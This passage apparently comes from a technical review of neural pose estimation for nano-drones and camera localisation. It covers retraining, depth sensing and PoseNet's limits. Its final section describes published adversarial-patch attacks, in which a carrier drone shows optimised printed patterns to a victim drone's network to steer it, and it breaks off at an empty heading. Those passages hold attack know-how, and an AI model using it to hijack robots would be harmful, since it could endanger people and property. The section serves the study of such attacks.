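Removing a distraction made the distance estimates worse, which Ferri and colleagues attribute to camera pitch. Suppose the camera is 1.3 m above the floor and the top of a person's head is at 1.75 m. From 3 m away, the top of the head is 8.5 degrees above the horizontal. If the camera pitches down by 10 degrees, the head appears 18.5 degrees above the centre of the view, where it would appear to a level camera from only 1.35 m away. A network that estimates distance from the head's position therefore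 has to account for the pitch as well. In a familiar room, it can infer the pitch from the background, for example from the height at which the floor meets the wall. Pasted photographs destroy this cue because their floors and horizons are at many different heights.

If this is right, the first network had learned a shortcut that gave correct answers in one room. The explanation fits the results, but the team did not test it separately, for example by measuring how well each network could recover the pitch.

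In the first room the drone lay flat on a cart, while in the second the researchers carried it by hand and constantly changed its pitch and roll. The drop in accuracy between the rooms therefore combines the effects of unfamiliar surroundings and unfamiliar camera angles. The benefit of background replacement is better established, because the researchers tested both networks on the same 8,737 frames.

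Background replacement needs no images from the new room, but it assumes that the changes are mostly behind the person and that the indoor photographs cover the kinds of background the drone will encounter. The person's lighting, clothes and way of walking are still those of the original laboratory. Zango and Lan credit the method with improvements of up to 40% in unseen real environments, but point out that a network trained this way still cannot adapt to anything new after deployment.

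### Measuring the pitch directly

The drone's motion sensors already estimate its pitch, so the drone doesn't need a wall to determine it. Cereda, Bonato and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-State Fusion*, gave this estimate to PULP-Frontnet as an extra input. A small branch turns the pitch into eight numbers, which join the 1,920 image features just before the last layer. This adds only 104 multiplications per image.

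The team compared designs on 5,000 images of eight people in an environment the network had never seen. It looked at the height output, where it expected pitch to matter most. *R²* for height was −58% without the measured pitch and 24% with it. On people filmed in the two laboratories that had supplied the training data, the median score rose only from 72% to 78%. This fits the idea that a network can estimate pitch from a familiar background but needs another source of pitch in an unfamiliar one. The results support Ferri's explanation of the distance errors less strongly, because the median score for distance in the familiar laboratories was 60% with or without the pitch, and the team published no distance scores for the new environment.

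In 60 short flights with three people, the version with measured pitch reduced the average distance error from 0.78 to 0.54 m and the height error from 0.54 to 0.34 m. In half the flights, the person knelt after six seconds. The original network tended to overshoot and lose sight of them, while the version with measured pitch followed the movement. The measured pitch is valid in any room, but it removes only one source of error, and a height score of 24% in the new environment is still poor.

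### Retraining with true poses from the new room

A more direct remedy is *fine-tuning*, training the network a little further on images from the place where it will work. In *On-device Self-supervised Learning of Visual Perception Tasks aboard Hardware-limited Nano-quadrotors*, Cereda, Rusci and colleagues (2024) first measured how much this could help if the drone had the true pose for every image.

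The team started with two versions of PULP-Frontnet, one trained on 2,600 real images and the other on 75,000 simulated ones. They used 4,700 images recorded in flight, showing three people in surroundings new to both networks. For each person, they fine-tuned on 512 images from a continuous 128-second stretch, left out the 25 seconds on either side, and tested on the rest.

| Original training | Fine-tuning with true poses | MAE (mixed units) | *R²* |
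|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | None | 0.50 | −9.3% |
| Real images | Another person, same environment | 0.39 | 23.5% |
| Real images | Same person, same environment | 0.35 | 41.5% |
| Simulated images | None | 0.61 | −55.0% |
| Simulated images | Another person, same environment | 0.38 | 29.1% |
| Simulated images | Same person, same environment | 0.27 | 57.4% |

For both networks, about 70% of the reduction in MAE came from fine-tuning on someone else in the same environment, and the rest came from adapting to the individual person. The simulation-trained network started lower and finished higher, probably because it was trained on more images with more variety.

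At an *R²* of −55%, the squared errors are 1.55 times as large as those of a constant guess at the test-set mean. Estimates that follow the true values can still score below zero if they have a constant offset. If the true distances have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and a network follows every change perfectly but adds 0.6 m each time, its *R²* is 1 − 0.36/0.25 = −44%. A network that has reverted to a constant output also scores below zero unless that constant equals the test-set mean. These two errors have very different effects in a closed loop, so a negative score alone isn't enough to predict how the drone will fly. The scores in the table are also averages over several outputs, so one very bad output can pull the average below zero while the others remain usable.

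The MAE column needs similar care because it combines three position errors in metres with a yaw error in radians, so an MAE of 0.50 does not mean an error of half a metre. If the MAE is the plain average of the errors in the four outputs, 0.50 could come from errors of 0.3 m in each direction and 1.1 radians in yaw, or from 0.5 m in each direction and 0.5 radians in yaw. The four errors that Palossi and colleagues published for the original test in 2021 average 0.24, and yaw contributes half of that. The unadapted network's 0.50 is about twice as high, but the test images differ in people, poses and camera movement as well as surroundings. The 2021 study with two laboratories used *R²* and had no height output, so its scores cannot be compared directly with the 2024 averages either.

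### Retraining without a motion-capture system

True poses require a room full of tracking cameras, which a drone in a stranger's corridor will not have. Cereda and colleagues therefore worked out a procedure based on the drone's *odometry*, its own running estimate of how it has moved. They call it self-supervised because the drone obtains the training signal from its own sensors. It would run as follows:

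1. The person stands at an agreed position relative to the drone, for instance 1 m in front of it and facing the camera.
2. The person stays there while the drone flies around and takes pictures. The pair repeats this in other parts of the room to vary the views.
3. For a small set of images, 32 in the experiments, the software calculates the person's relative pose from the known starting position and the drone's movement since then. These poses replace the motion-capture labels.
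4. For pairs of images taken two seconds apart, the software checks whether the network's two estimates agree with the movement that the drone recorded in between.
5. The software adjusts the network to reduce both kinds of error and makes five passes through the images.

The check in step 4 is the *state-consistency loss*, which *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Supervised Learning of Spatial Perception Tasks* (2021) also describes. The full version compares positions and angles in three dimensions. Along a single line, it reduces to

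loss = |(*D̂*₁ − *m*) − *D̂*₂|

where *D̂*₁ and *D̂*₂ are the two distance estimates and *m* is how far the drone has moved towards the person. If the first estimate is 2.0 m and the drone moves forward by 0.5 m, the second should be 1.5 m. A second estimate of 1.8 m gives a loss of 0.3 m. The software can calculate this without knowing the true distance.

For the same reason, the consistency check can't detect an error that shifts both estimates equally. Estimates of 2.3 and 1.8 m also differ by 0.5 m, so the loss is zero even if the person is 0.3 m closer than estimated. The check trains the network on how its estimate should change, while the labelled images of step 3 train it to estimate the correct distance.

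The person must stand still because the drone does not measure their movement. If they walk a distance *p* away from the drone between the two pictures, two correct estimates have a loss of |*p*|, while a network that always returns the same number has a loss of |*m*|, where *m* is the drone's own movement. When the person walks 1 m and the drone moves 0.4 m, the constant network therefore has the lower loss. In the experiments, retraining with the consistency loss alone on people who moved about turned the network into a constant predictor. This happened even with perfect odometry, so the cause was the false assumption that the person stood still, not errors in the drone's position. A network can also give a constant output on unfamiliar images without any retraining, but here the retraining caused it.

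When the team supplied the person's true movement, the consistency loss achieved 93% of the improvement available from true poses if the odometry was perfect, and 85% if it contained simulated errors. When the person's movement was unknown, using 32 labelled images and applying the consistency loss to all the others achieved up to 39%. Restricting the loss to 128 images of people standing still raised this to 50%.

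The researchers report that adaptation reduced MAE by up to 30% from the simulation-trained network's initial 0.61, with several variants ending at 0.41 to 0.43. Those results are only 14 to 18% better than the 0.50 that the network trained on real images achieved without adaptation. For this test, the team selected moments from existing recordings in which the person happened to be almost motionless, rather than carrying out the cooperative routine. It also simulated the odometry errors, deliberately making them larger than the drone's optical-flow sensor should produce.

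The time needed for fine-tuning depends on how much of the network changes. Fine-tuning only the batch-normalisation parameters, 0.33% of the total, takes an estimated 22 seconds for 128 images on the GAP9 chip. The older GAP8 chip, which the Crazyflie's vision board carries, would need almost 16 minutes. The battery lasts seven minutes, so the drone would have to land first. Collecting the images also takes time, and their variety matters more than their number. When the team halved the number of images by halving the flight time, the MAE with true poses rose by about 27%. It rose by 10% when the team kept the full flight time and took pictures half as often.

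All of this assumes the room stays much as it was during fine-tuning. The person has to cooperate, and the optical-flow sensor needs visible features on the floor to limit its drift. A drone that flies through ten rooms might need ten rounds of fine-tuning, and the study did not test how well a network fine-tuned in one environment works in another.

### Flights after retraining

*Training on the Fly* tested the method in flight. The team chose an arena and a person unlike those in the original training data, collected 512 images there, and fine-tuned eight networks, four with true poses and four with the self-supervised method. The team flew each of these and the two original networks three times, and made one more flight using motion capture. A flight ended early if the person left the camera's view or the drone left the 6×6 m arena.

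With the original PULP-Frontnet, trained on real images, the drone completed 0% of the path in all three flights. The network consistently underestimated the distance to the person, so the drone backed away when it should have approached. Either a fixed underestimate or an estimate that barely changes with distance could cause this, and a 6 m arena may be too small to determine which one did.

The simulation-trained network completed 91% of the path on average, and the self-supervised networks completed between 92 and 100%. Of the four versions fine-tuned with true poses, three completed 100% and one completed 76%, because the team stopped one of its flights when the drone came close to the person. All the flights involved one person in one arena, and the difference between 91 and 100% amounts to one failed flight, so it is weak evidence of which network is better. The evidence that the original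 network fails is much stronger, because it failed in all three flights.

Fine-tuning only the last layer produced the best self-supervised network. Its mean horizontal position error was 0.78 m, 26% lower than the 1.05 m of the simulation-trained network before fine-tuning. The other three self-supervised versions had errors of about 1 m, only a few centimetres lower than the original network's.

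Training only the last layer also takes very little computation. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the chip can compute each image's 1,920 features during the flight and store those instead of the image. Five training passes over 512 images then take 0.51 seconds on GAP9 and 6.6 seconds on GAP8. The test flights used GAP8 because GAP9 was not yet available as a module for the Crazyflie, and the team timed the training on both chips separately.

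### Adding a coarse depth sensor

A sensor that measures distance directly depends much less on what the wall looks like. In *Sim-to-Real Vision-depth Fusion CNNs for Robust Pose Estimation Aboard Autonomous Nano-quadcopters*, Crupi, Cereda and colleagues (2023) fitted the Crazyflie with a tiny sensor that times the return of reflected light and produces an 8×8 grid of distances 15 times a second. The manufacturer specifies an error of up to 11% between 20 cm and 4 m, or about 16 cm at 1.5 m. The grid is too coarse to show which way a person is facing, so the network still needs the camera.

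The depth grid enters PULP-Frontnet halfway through, as one of the 64 maps that feed the third block. The team trained the network only in simulation, generating hundreds of thousands of images from 27 models of people, with random walking poses, 20 textures for walls and floors, and 22 randomly placed objects. In half of the training examples, the software hid either the camera image or the depth grid to keep the network from relying on just one.

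On 3,000 real test images, the combined network's distance estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with the true distances. The published improvement of 30% implies a correlation of about 0.38 for the original PULP-Frontnet. A constant offset alone can make *R²* negative, but correlation ignores such offsets, so it shows that the original network's estimates still loosely followed the true distance in these surroundings.

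Two people then walked a set path in an arena that was not in any network's training data. The drone made three flights with each person for each network. The table shows these flights beside the later ones from *Training on the Fly*.

| Network | Flights | Path completed | Mean horizontal error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULP-Frontnet, real images | Crupi and colleagues | 85% | 0.99 |
| Camera only, simulated images | Crupi and colleagues | 95% | 0.70 |
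| Camera and depth, simulated images | Crupi and colleagues | 100% | 0.42 |
| PULP-Frontnet, real images | *Training on the Fly* | 0% | 2.68 |
| Camera only, simulated images | *Training on the Fly* | 91% | 1.05 |
| Self-supervised, last layer only | *Training on the Fly* | 100% | 0.78 |
| True poses, all parameters | *Training on the Fly* | 100% | 0.70 |

About half of the improvement in the first three rows came from simulated training and half from the depth sensor. In flight, the depth version's distance estimates were off by an average of 0.36 m, compared with 0.67 m for the camera-only network trained in simulation and 0.79 m for the original.

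PULP-Frontnet completed 85% of the path in one unfamiliar setting and none of it in the other, so a test in one new room is a poor predictor of performance in another. The network trained on real images had lower errors than the simulation-trained camera network on the 4,700 recorded test images from 2024, but it did worse in both sets of flights.

The depth sensor's weight matters on a 27 g aircraft. When Crupi's team flew the original camera-only network with the sensor attached but unused, the extra weight raised the position error from 0.99 to 1.24 m. The sensor also draws 313 mW, more than three times as much as the vision chip. It requires no preparation in the new room and no cooperation from the person, but the person must be within its range. Another object at a similar distance may fall into the same cells of the grid, and the drone then needs the camera image to tell which one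 is the person.

### Successors in 2026

In their gate-racing study, Carlotti and colleagues applied the state-consistency loss to a gate, which never moves, so no person had to stand still. They fine-tuned their simulation-trained network with this loss alone, and the correlation between estimated and true values rose from 38 to 88% for distance and from 5 to 82% for yaw. Ten 30-second recordings were enough to beat every alternative they tried, and forty gave nearly the full benefit.

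Two of those alternatives assumed less about the robot. One filtered the images to leave mainly edges, which should make simulated and real images look more alike. The other trained the network to produce similar feature statistics for both kinds of image. Their average distance errors were 57 and 66 cm, no better than guessing the mean. The drone's record of its own movement therefore provided information that making the images look alike did not.

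This loss leaves a constant offset undetermined, and the researchers propose correcting it with a small batch of images with known gate positions. For their published errors, however, they calculated the offset from the whole test set, so a drone with only a few calibration images might do somewhat worse. The adapted network also fails when much of the gate is outside the picture or when the camera is at a narrow angle to the gate, and the team has not yet tested it in a closed loop.

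*Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression* (2026) is part of broader research on image regression, including head-pose estimation. It uses *test-time adaptation*, in which a network keeps updating its parameters during use, from unlabelled images alone. With this method, a drone would need neither the cooperative person nor the odometry. However, the network's training would depend on where the drone flew. If a wrong estimate turned the camera towards a blank wall, the next update would use pictures of the wall.

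## Camera localisation networks away from their training paths

A person-following drone estimates a person's pose relative to itself, whereas a drone that navigates by a map needs its own pose in the fixed coordinates of a building or street. A network can estimate this from a single image too. Most such networks learn one place, and their output is meaningless elsewhere. Even within that place, they can fail a few metres from the paths where their developers recorded the training images.

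An image of a known place can be OOD because of its *viewpoint* or its *appearance*. If the viewpoint is unfamiliar, the camera is somewhere it never was during training, so the correct pose is one the network has never had to output. If the appearance is unfamiliar, as with the same street corner at night, the correct pose may be in the training set, but the pixels look different.

### PoseNet

Direct regression of camera pose began with Kendall, Grimes and Cipolla (2015), in *PoseNet*. They took GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, and replaced its label scores with seven numbers. Three give the camera's position *x*, and four form a quaternion *q*, which encodes a rotation in three dimensions. The loss for one image is

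loss = ‖*x̂* − *x*‖ + *β*‖*q̂*/‖*q̂*‖ − *q*‖

where the double bars mean length and *β* balances metres against rotation. The best *β* lay between 120 and 750 indoors and between 250 and 2,000 outdoors.

To collect PoseNet's outdoor training data, a pedestrian filmed five sites in Cambridge with a phone. Structure-from-motion software, which reconstructs a scene in 3D from overlapping photographs, supplied the camera poses. The test images came from separate walks. PoseNet took 5 ms per image. At King's College, a site of 140×40 m, its median error was 1.92 m and 5.4 degrees. On 7-Scenes, a set of indoor scenes a few metres across, its median position errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.59 m.

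Kendall and colleagues also tried copying the pose of the training image with the most similar features. PoseNet had a lower position error in nine of the twelve scenes, and they concluded that it could estimate poses beyond its training examples. But on Street, the largest scene, the position error was 1.95 m for copying and 3.67 m for PoseNet.

The team also tried images with fog, rain, dusk and motion blur. Structure from motion failed on these, so the researchers had no true poses and judged the estimates by eye, laying a rendered view over each photograph. Blur made a building's outline look larger, and PoseNet then placed the camera too close to the building.

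### Positions as sums of learned base poses

Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, examined the last layer of such networks. This layer multiplies the image's features *α*₁ … *α*ₙ by a matrix of weights and adds a constant. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers gives a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, so the estimated position is

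*ĉ* = *c*_b + *α*₁*c*₁ + *α*₂*c*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*c*ₙ

Here *c*_b is the constant and each *c*ⱼ is the position part of one column. Each column also has an orientation part, and Sattler's team calls the columns *base poses*. After training, the base poses are fixed and the image affects only the weights *α*.

Suppose all the training cameras are on a pavement, at points (*x*, 0) with *x* between 0 and 10 m, facing a building whose front wall runs along *y* = 10 m. The test camera is at (5, 2), two metres nearer the wall. The network has a constant of zero and two base positions.

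If the base positions are (1, 0) and (3, 0), the estimate is (*α*₁ + 3*α*₂, 0). This expression can match every training position exactly, so minimising the training loss does not require changing it. But its second coordinate is zero for any weights, so the estimate for the test camera is at least 2 m off.

Now suppose the base positions are (2, 1) and (2, −1). The estimate is (2*α*₁ + 2*α*₂, *α*₁ − *α*₂), which equals the true position, (5, 2), when *α*₁ = 2.25 and *α*₂ = 0.25. However, every training image required equal weights, so the earlier layers were never trained to produce unequal ones when the building looks larger. If they return 1.25 and 1.25, the estimate is (5, 0) again. Many networks also apply a ReLU just before the last layer, which rules out negative weights. Such a network could not output the position (3, 2), which requires weights of 1.75 and −0.25.

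Sattler and colleagues trained PoseNet and MapNet, a later network of the same kind, on images taken while riding up an escalator, and tested them on images from the neighbouring lane. They also trained them on images taken while walking along a row of façades, and tested them on images taken from farther away. Most of MapNet's base positions lay along the training line. PoseNet's were scattered more widely, but it also placed the test cameras on the line. The algebra shows only that a network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail this way, not that it must.

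When the training path covered a plane, the base positions lay roughly in that plane. Drones often survey a site at constant altitude, which also puts every training camera in one plane, so a network trained on a survey from 30 m could keep estimating an altitude of about 30 m while the drone descends.

With more varied paths, the two networks interpolated well in some places, such as where the test path crossed the training path. Elsewhere they placed the camera near the most similar-looking part of the training path. Extra recordings from other parts of the site do not necessarily help, because the weights select different base poses in different places.

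### Calculating a pose from matches

A structure-based method starts from a 3D model of the site. It finds image points that correspond to known points in the model, which gives a set of *2D–3D matches*, and calculates where the camera must be for those points to appear where they do. For a camera at position *c* with rotation *R*, a model point *X* has camera coordinates (*X*′, *Y*′, *Z*′) = *R*(*X* − *c*). Measured from the image centre, it appears at

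*u* = *f*·*X*′/*Z*′,  *v* = *f*·*Y*′/*Z*′

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Finding *R* and *c* from *n* such matches is the *perspective-n-point* problem. The pose has six unknowns and each match gives two equations, so three matches usually leave a handful of candidate poses and further matches decide between them.

The position of the camera beside the pavement is easy to calculate if its direction is known. Suppose the focal length *f* is 500 pixels and two window corners are at (2, 10) and (8, 10). They appear 187.5 pixels to the left and right of the image centre, so they are 375 pixels apart. Since 375 = 500 × 6/depth, the wall is 8 m away and the camera is at *y* = 2. The corners are equally far from the centre, so *x* = 5. The calculation works even though no training camera stood there, as long as the software can still recognise the corners.

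A third match can be used to check the pose. A chimney at (6, 14) should appear 500 × 1/12 = 42 pixels right of centre. If the software has matched it to a point at 150 pixels, either that match or the pose is wrong. Real images produce many false matches, so the software usually applies *RANSAC* (random sample consensus). It picks a few matches at random, calculates a pose from them and counts how many of the other matches fit that pose to within a few pixels. After many repetitions, it keeps the pose that fits the most matches.

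The number of agreeing matches and their remaining pixel errors can be measured in flight without knowing the true pose. When the viewpoint differed too much from the training images, Active Search, the structure-based method in Sattler's tests, found too few matches and returned no pose, which a flight controller can respond to. For the same image, a basic direct regressor returns a pose as seven numbers with no measure of confidence, as Zangeneh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression*. Keypoint checks for camera-guided landing also rely on measurements that are available without the true pose.

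When test and training images overlapped little, Active Search sometimes returned an inaccurate pose instead of none, so it does not always warn of failure. A façade with identical windows could also produce many matches that agree on the wrong position.

### The comparison with image retrieval

Sattler's team also compared the regressors with *image retrieval*, a much simpler method that finds the training image most similar to the new one and copies its pose. They used DenseVLAD, which summarises each image with hand-designed features and needs no training on the site. A variant interpolates between the poses of the 20 most similar images. The table gives median position errors in metres for the Cambridge scenes.

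| Method | King's College | Old Hospital | Shop Façade | St Mary's Church | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoseNet, improved loss | 0.99 | 2.17 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 20.7 |
| MapNet | 1.07 | 1.94 | 1.49 | 2.00 | – |
| Retrieval, copied pose | 2.80 | 4.01 | 1.11 | 2.31 | 5.16 |
| Retrieval, interpolated | 1.48 | 2.68 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 15.4 |
| Active Search | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.85 |

No published single-image regressor consistently beat image retrieval, which copies the pose of a similar training image. On the Street scene, retrieval was four times as accurate as the improved PoseNet, and Active Search was more accurate than both on every scene. The large blank walls in the TUM LSI dataset should have favoured learned features, but interpolated retrieval had a median error of 0.49 m, compared with 1.31 m for the best regressor. On car recordings, versions of MapNet beat retrieval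 on a 1.1 km route but were much worse than it on a 9.6 km route.

To test whether more data would close the gap, the researchers rendered views from a 3D model of Shop Façade. MapNet's median error fell from 1.07 m with 203 training images to 0.33 m with 9,412 images on a 25 cm grid reaching up to 3 m from the original path. Interpolated retrieval had an error of 0.38 m with the same 9,412 images, and Active Search had an error of 0.01 m with only the original 203.

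### Synthetic views, maps and relative poses

Ng, Lopez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *Reassessing the Limitations of CNN Methods for Camera Pose Regression*, replied that the problem was the training poses, not the networks' capacity. The cameras in Street's training set face mainly in four directions, 90 degrees apart. When the team trained a network on the real test views, its median error was 0.89 m, so the scene was not too complex to learn. Training with synthetic views rendered at the test poses gave an error of 3.54 m, compared with 6.42 m for retrieval. A drone's developers would not know the test poses in advance, so these figures indicate what better coverage could achieve. They also support Sattler's view that regressors depend heavily on coverage.

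Later work generates such coverage automatically. *Adversarial Exploitation of Data Diversity Improves Visual Localization* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presented RAP, which builds a 3D model of the site out of many small coloured ellipsoids and renders training images from it. Outdoors, it shifts the original camera poses by around 1.5 m and 4 degrees and varies the lighting. On Shop Façade, the new poses reduced the median error from 103 to 75 cm, and varied appearance reduced it to 60 cm. A larger network and a training step that made real and rendered images produce similar features reduced it to 33 cm.

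The team then removed every training image, real or synthetic, within a certain distance and angle of the test camera. A gap of 20 cm and 1 degree made almost no difference. A gap of 30 cm and 1.5 degrees raised the median error to 40 cm, and one of 80 cm and 2.5 degrees raised it to 49 cm, with a largest error of 2.42 m. The network can therefore estimate poses across a gap in its training images, but less accurately as the gap widens. On a scene from Sattler's study, RAP followed the test path closely through two areas without training cameras when it was trained with shifts of 3.5 m and 60 degrees, but its errors were high when it was trained with smaller rotations.

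Other networks compute the pose in two steps. Marepo first estimates the 3D positions of the scene points visible in the image, then regresses the camera pose from them. GRLoc (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) divides the image into a 16×16 grid. For each cell, it estimates a viewing direction and a point one unit from the camera, both in the site's coordinates. A fixed formula then finds the camera pose that best fits these estimates. On Shop Façade, the same architecture had a median error of 39 cm when trained to output the pose directly and 15 cm with the geometric step.

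The base-pose argument still partly applies to GRLoc, because its position estimate depends linearly on the average of the estimated points once the rotation is fixed. If every training camera stood on one line, the network could fit all of them by estimating points that place the camera on that line for any image.

Relative pose regression avoids this problem in a different way. Reloc3r, by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), retrieves ten similar images with known poses. For each one, a network estimates the rotation and the direction of travel to the new camera. Lines drawn from the known cameras in these directions should meet at the new position. With reference cameras at (0, 0) and (10, 0), the directions to a camera at (5, 2) are (5, 2) and (−5, 2), and the lines cross at (5, 2). A camera to the side of the line through the reference cameras is thus easy to locate, provided the directions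 are accurate. A camera on that line, such as one at (7, 0), is difficult to locate because both direction lines run along the pavement and don't cross at a single point. Dong and colleagues list this as a failure case. They trained the network once, on about eight million image pairs from many places, so it needs no further training for a new site.

The next table gives median errors averaged over the four Cambridge scenes other than Street. GLACE estimates a 3D point for each part of the image and then solves the perspective-n-point problem.

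| Method | Position (cm) | Rotation (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| PoseNet | 204 | 6.2 |
| Retrieval, interpolated | 167 | 4.9 |
| RAP | 56 | 1.3 |
| Reloc3r | 38 | 0.5 |
| GRLoc | 37 | 0.7 |
| Active Search | 29 | 0.6 |
| GLACE | 12 | 0.3 |
| GRLoc with refinement | 11 | 0.25 |

On these scenes, the new regressors clearly beat the retrieval method of 2019, so that part of the criticism is out of date. The gap to structure-based methods has narrowed, but GRLoc's position error is still three times that of GLACE. GRLoc's refined version closes the gap by rendering a view from the first estimate, matching it to the photograph and calculating a new pose from 2D–3D matches. This makes it largely a structure-based method. Networks trained on a single site still depend on coverage. The survey *Video Understanding* (2026) warns that, without dense viewpoints or strong prior knowledge of the scene,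 direct regression may behave like retrieval.

### When the viewpoint is familiar but the light is not

The base-pose argument concerns positions that the weighted sum of base poses cannot produce or that training never required it to produce. A change of light can cause errors even at a familiar position, because the earlier layers compute the wrong weights. Li, Tan and colleagues tested this by training on 246 daytime images from the city of Aachen and testing on 13 night images. Adding varied lighting to RAP reduced its median rotation error from 76 degrees to 13.7 degrees, but the position error barely changed, from 134 to 130 in the 3D model's arbitrary units.

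Structure-based methods are not necessarily more accurate here. GLACE had errors of 482 units and 36 degrees on the night images, and the related method ACE had errors of 914 units and 90 degrees. Both learn to recognise scene points from the training images, and geometry can't correct the pose if they get most of those points wrong. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 13 test images.

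### Results on aerial images

Dong and colleagues tested Reloc3r on ACID, a set of outdoor aerial videos that it was not trained on. They scored estimates of the relative pose between two images from 0 to 100, giving no credit for errors above a chosen angle. With a 5-degree limit, Reloc3r scored 38, earlier pose regressors scored at most 4, and MASt3R, which matches pixels between the images, scored 52. With a 20-degree limit, Reloc3r scored 70 and MASt3R scored 74. Pose regression on aerial images has therefore improved greatly, and matching leads mainly when high accuracy matters. The scores are based on angles between pairs of images and don't measure how accurately a drone's position is estimated in metres.

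*SatFix* (2026) estimates a drone's position and heading on a satellite map from one slanted aerial photograph. The median errors were 45.7 m, which can place a drone on the wrong street, and 20.8 degrees. Position errors were within 10 m for 17% of the images. Using nine views reduced the median errors to 22.0 m and 8.7 degrees. The 2019 argument about training paths applies less directly to this network because it receives the map as an input and does not have to store one site's coordinates in its weights.

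*Scene-agnostic Pose Regression for Visual Localization* (2025) also removes the need to train on each site, but its poses are relative to the first image of a sequence, so a drone would need another source for its starting position on the map. Much of the work on locating drones avoids direct regression. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) divides the field into retrieval, matching and combinations of the two, and notes that retrieval has a built-in error because it gives the drone the position of the stored image. *PiLoT* (2026) aligns the pixels of the drone's image with a 3D model, which keeps the geometric calculation that PoseNet left out.

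## Printed patterns carried by a second drone

Two studies from 2023 examined whether an attacker could choose the error a pose network makes by flying a printed adversarial patch into the camera's view on a second drone. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper, computed patches against PULP-Frontnet, the person-following network of Palossi and colleagues, and tested them on stored images. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), a longer flight study, used several patches, attacked the quantised network and tried the attack with real drones. The group had announced the plan in a 2022 poster, *Adversarial Attacks On Aerial Vehicle Policies* (Hanfeld, Hönig and colleagues).

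The *attacker* is the person behind the attack, the *carrier* is the drone that carries the patch, and the *victim* is the drone whose camera sees it. A carrier can follow the victim and keep the patch in a particular part of the picture, whereas a patch on a wall drops out of view as soon as the victim turns away. The attack can therefore last longer, and the attacker can change its effect during it.

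### What the attacker must know

This is a white-box attack, because computing the patch requires the network's parameters. Anyone can obtain PULP-Frontnet's parameters, since Palossi's team published the trained network. The attacker does not need access to the victim drone's electronics or camera images.

Flying the carrier requires more knowledge. Hanfeld and colleagues steer it with a rule they call the attacker policy. For each pose that the patch is meant to produce, the software predicts where the victim would go if its network returned exactly that pose. It selects the pose that would bring the victim closest to where the attacker wants it, then moves the carrier so that the patch appears in the matching part of the victim's camera image. The software repeats the selection as the victim moves.

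The attacker therefore has to know the position and orientation of both drones in shared coordinates, the optical properties of the victim's camera, and how the victim's flight software responds to a pose estimate. The policy does not use the position of the person the victim is following.

All of this is easier to obtain in the attacker's own laboratory than outdoors, where the attacker would have to measure the heading of a 10 cm aircraft from a distance. If that measurement is wrong by 10 degrees, a patch meant for the centre of the picture, one metre ahead, appears as far off centre as if the carrier had flown 18 cm to the side. Because the network's output depends on where the patch appears, the victim may then act on a different pose from the one the attacker intended. The team added small random shifts while computing the patches, which should give some tolerance, but it did not measure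 how much error in the drones' positions the attack can withstand in flight.

The policy also assumes that the patch works perfectly. If a patch meant to place the person one metre to the side places them only half a metre away, the software still predicts the larger movement. Choosing again at each step accounts for where the victim has ended up, but it doesn't correct the faulty prediction.

### The objective

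The attacker begins by choosing a few false poses, for example a person one metre ahead and one metre to the side. In the workshop paper, the computation then looks for one patch *P*, and one placement *T*ₖ for each chosen pose *p*ₖ, that together minimise

*L* = average over images *C* of Σₖ ‖*p*ₖ − *f*(*C* with *P* placed at *T*ₖ)‖

Here *f* is the network. If the chosen pose is (1, −1, 0) and the network returns (1.1, −0.8, 0.1), the distance between them is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.24 m. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters to bring its output closer to the true pose. The attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes part of the picture to bring the output closer to a false pose.

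The average covers thousands of images with people in different places, so the patch has to work wherever the person stands, whereas an attack on a single image could exploit details of that image.

A placement is the patch's position and size in the picture, which the attacker sets by moving the carrier sideways, up and down, or nearer to the camera. Hanfeld and colleagues left out rotation because an ordinary quadrotor cannot hold a tilt without accelerating sideways. Once the computation is finished, the attacker can change the network's output by moving the same patch to another part of the picture.

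In the flight study, the carrier drone can hold several patches and turn to show a different one. For each chosen pose, the objective gives the most weight to the patch that already brings the network's estimate closest to it, which lets the patches specialise in different poses.

The chosen poses contain three position values but no yaw. Leaving out yaw would matter a great deal with Palossi's original controller, which uses the yaw estimate to choose where around the person the drone should hover. Palossi's team released the network without its flight software, so Hanfeld and colleagues wrote their own controller, which they describe as keeping the person in the centre of the camera's view. Their results may not carry over to the original controller.

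### Four ways to find the patch and its placement

The team compared four methods, which differ mainly in how they treat the placement. *Fixed optimisation*, which the team adapted from an earlier attack on person detectors, draws the placements at random and then improves only the patch. If a placement suits a chosen pose badly, the method can compensate only by changing the patch.

*Joint optimisation* improves the patch and the placements together in small steps, each meant to lower the loss. It can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. For example, a patch at the left edge of the picture might work better on the right, but moving it there gradually would take it through positions where it works worse.

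*Split optimisation* alternates between improving the patch with the placements fixed and trying many random placements for each chosen pose, keeping the best. The random trials can jump across the bad region in the middle of the picture. *Hybrid optimisation* starts with the joint method and then adds the random trials.

With two chosen poses, the hybrid method had the lowest loss in both studies. In the workshop paper, its loss was 42% lower than that of the joint method and 4% lower than that of the split method. In the flight study, the gaps shrank to 14% and 0.5%. Because of its random trials, the hybrid method took about 30 times as long to compute as the joint method in the workshop paper and about 10 times as long in the flight study, so the team came to prefer the joint method. On the quantised network, the joint method had the lowest loss, although the differences were small.

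The ranking of joint, split and hybrid is therefore uncertain. Their advantage over fixed placement is much clearer, because all three optimised the patch's placement and all three beat fixed placement in both studies. The success of an attack depends on the patch's position in the picture as well as its pattern.

### Results on stored images

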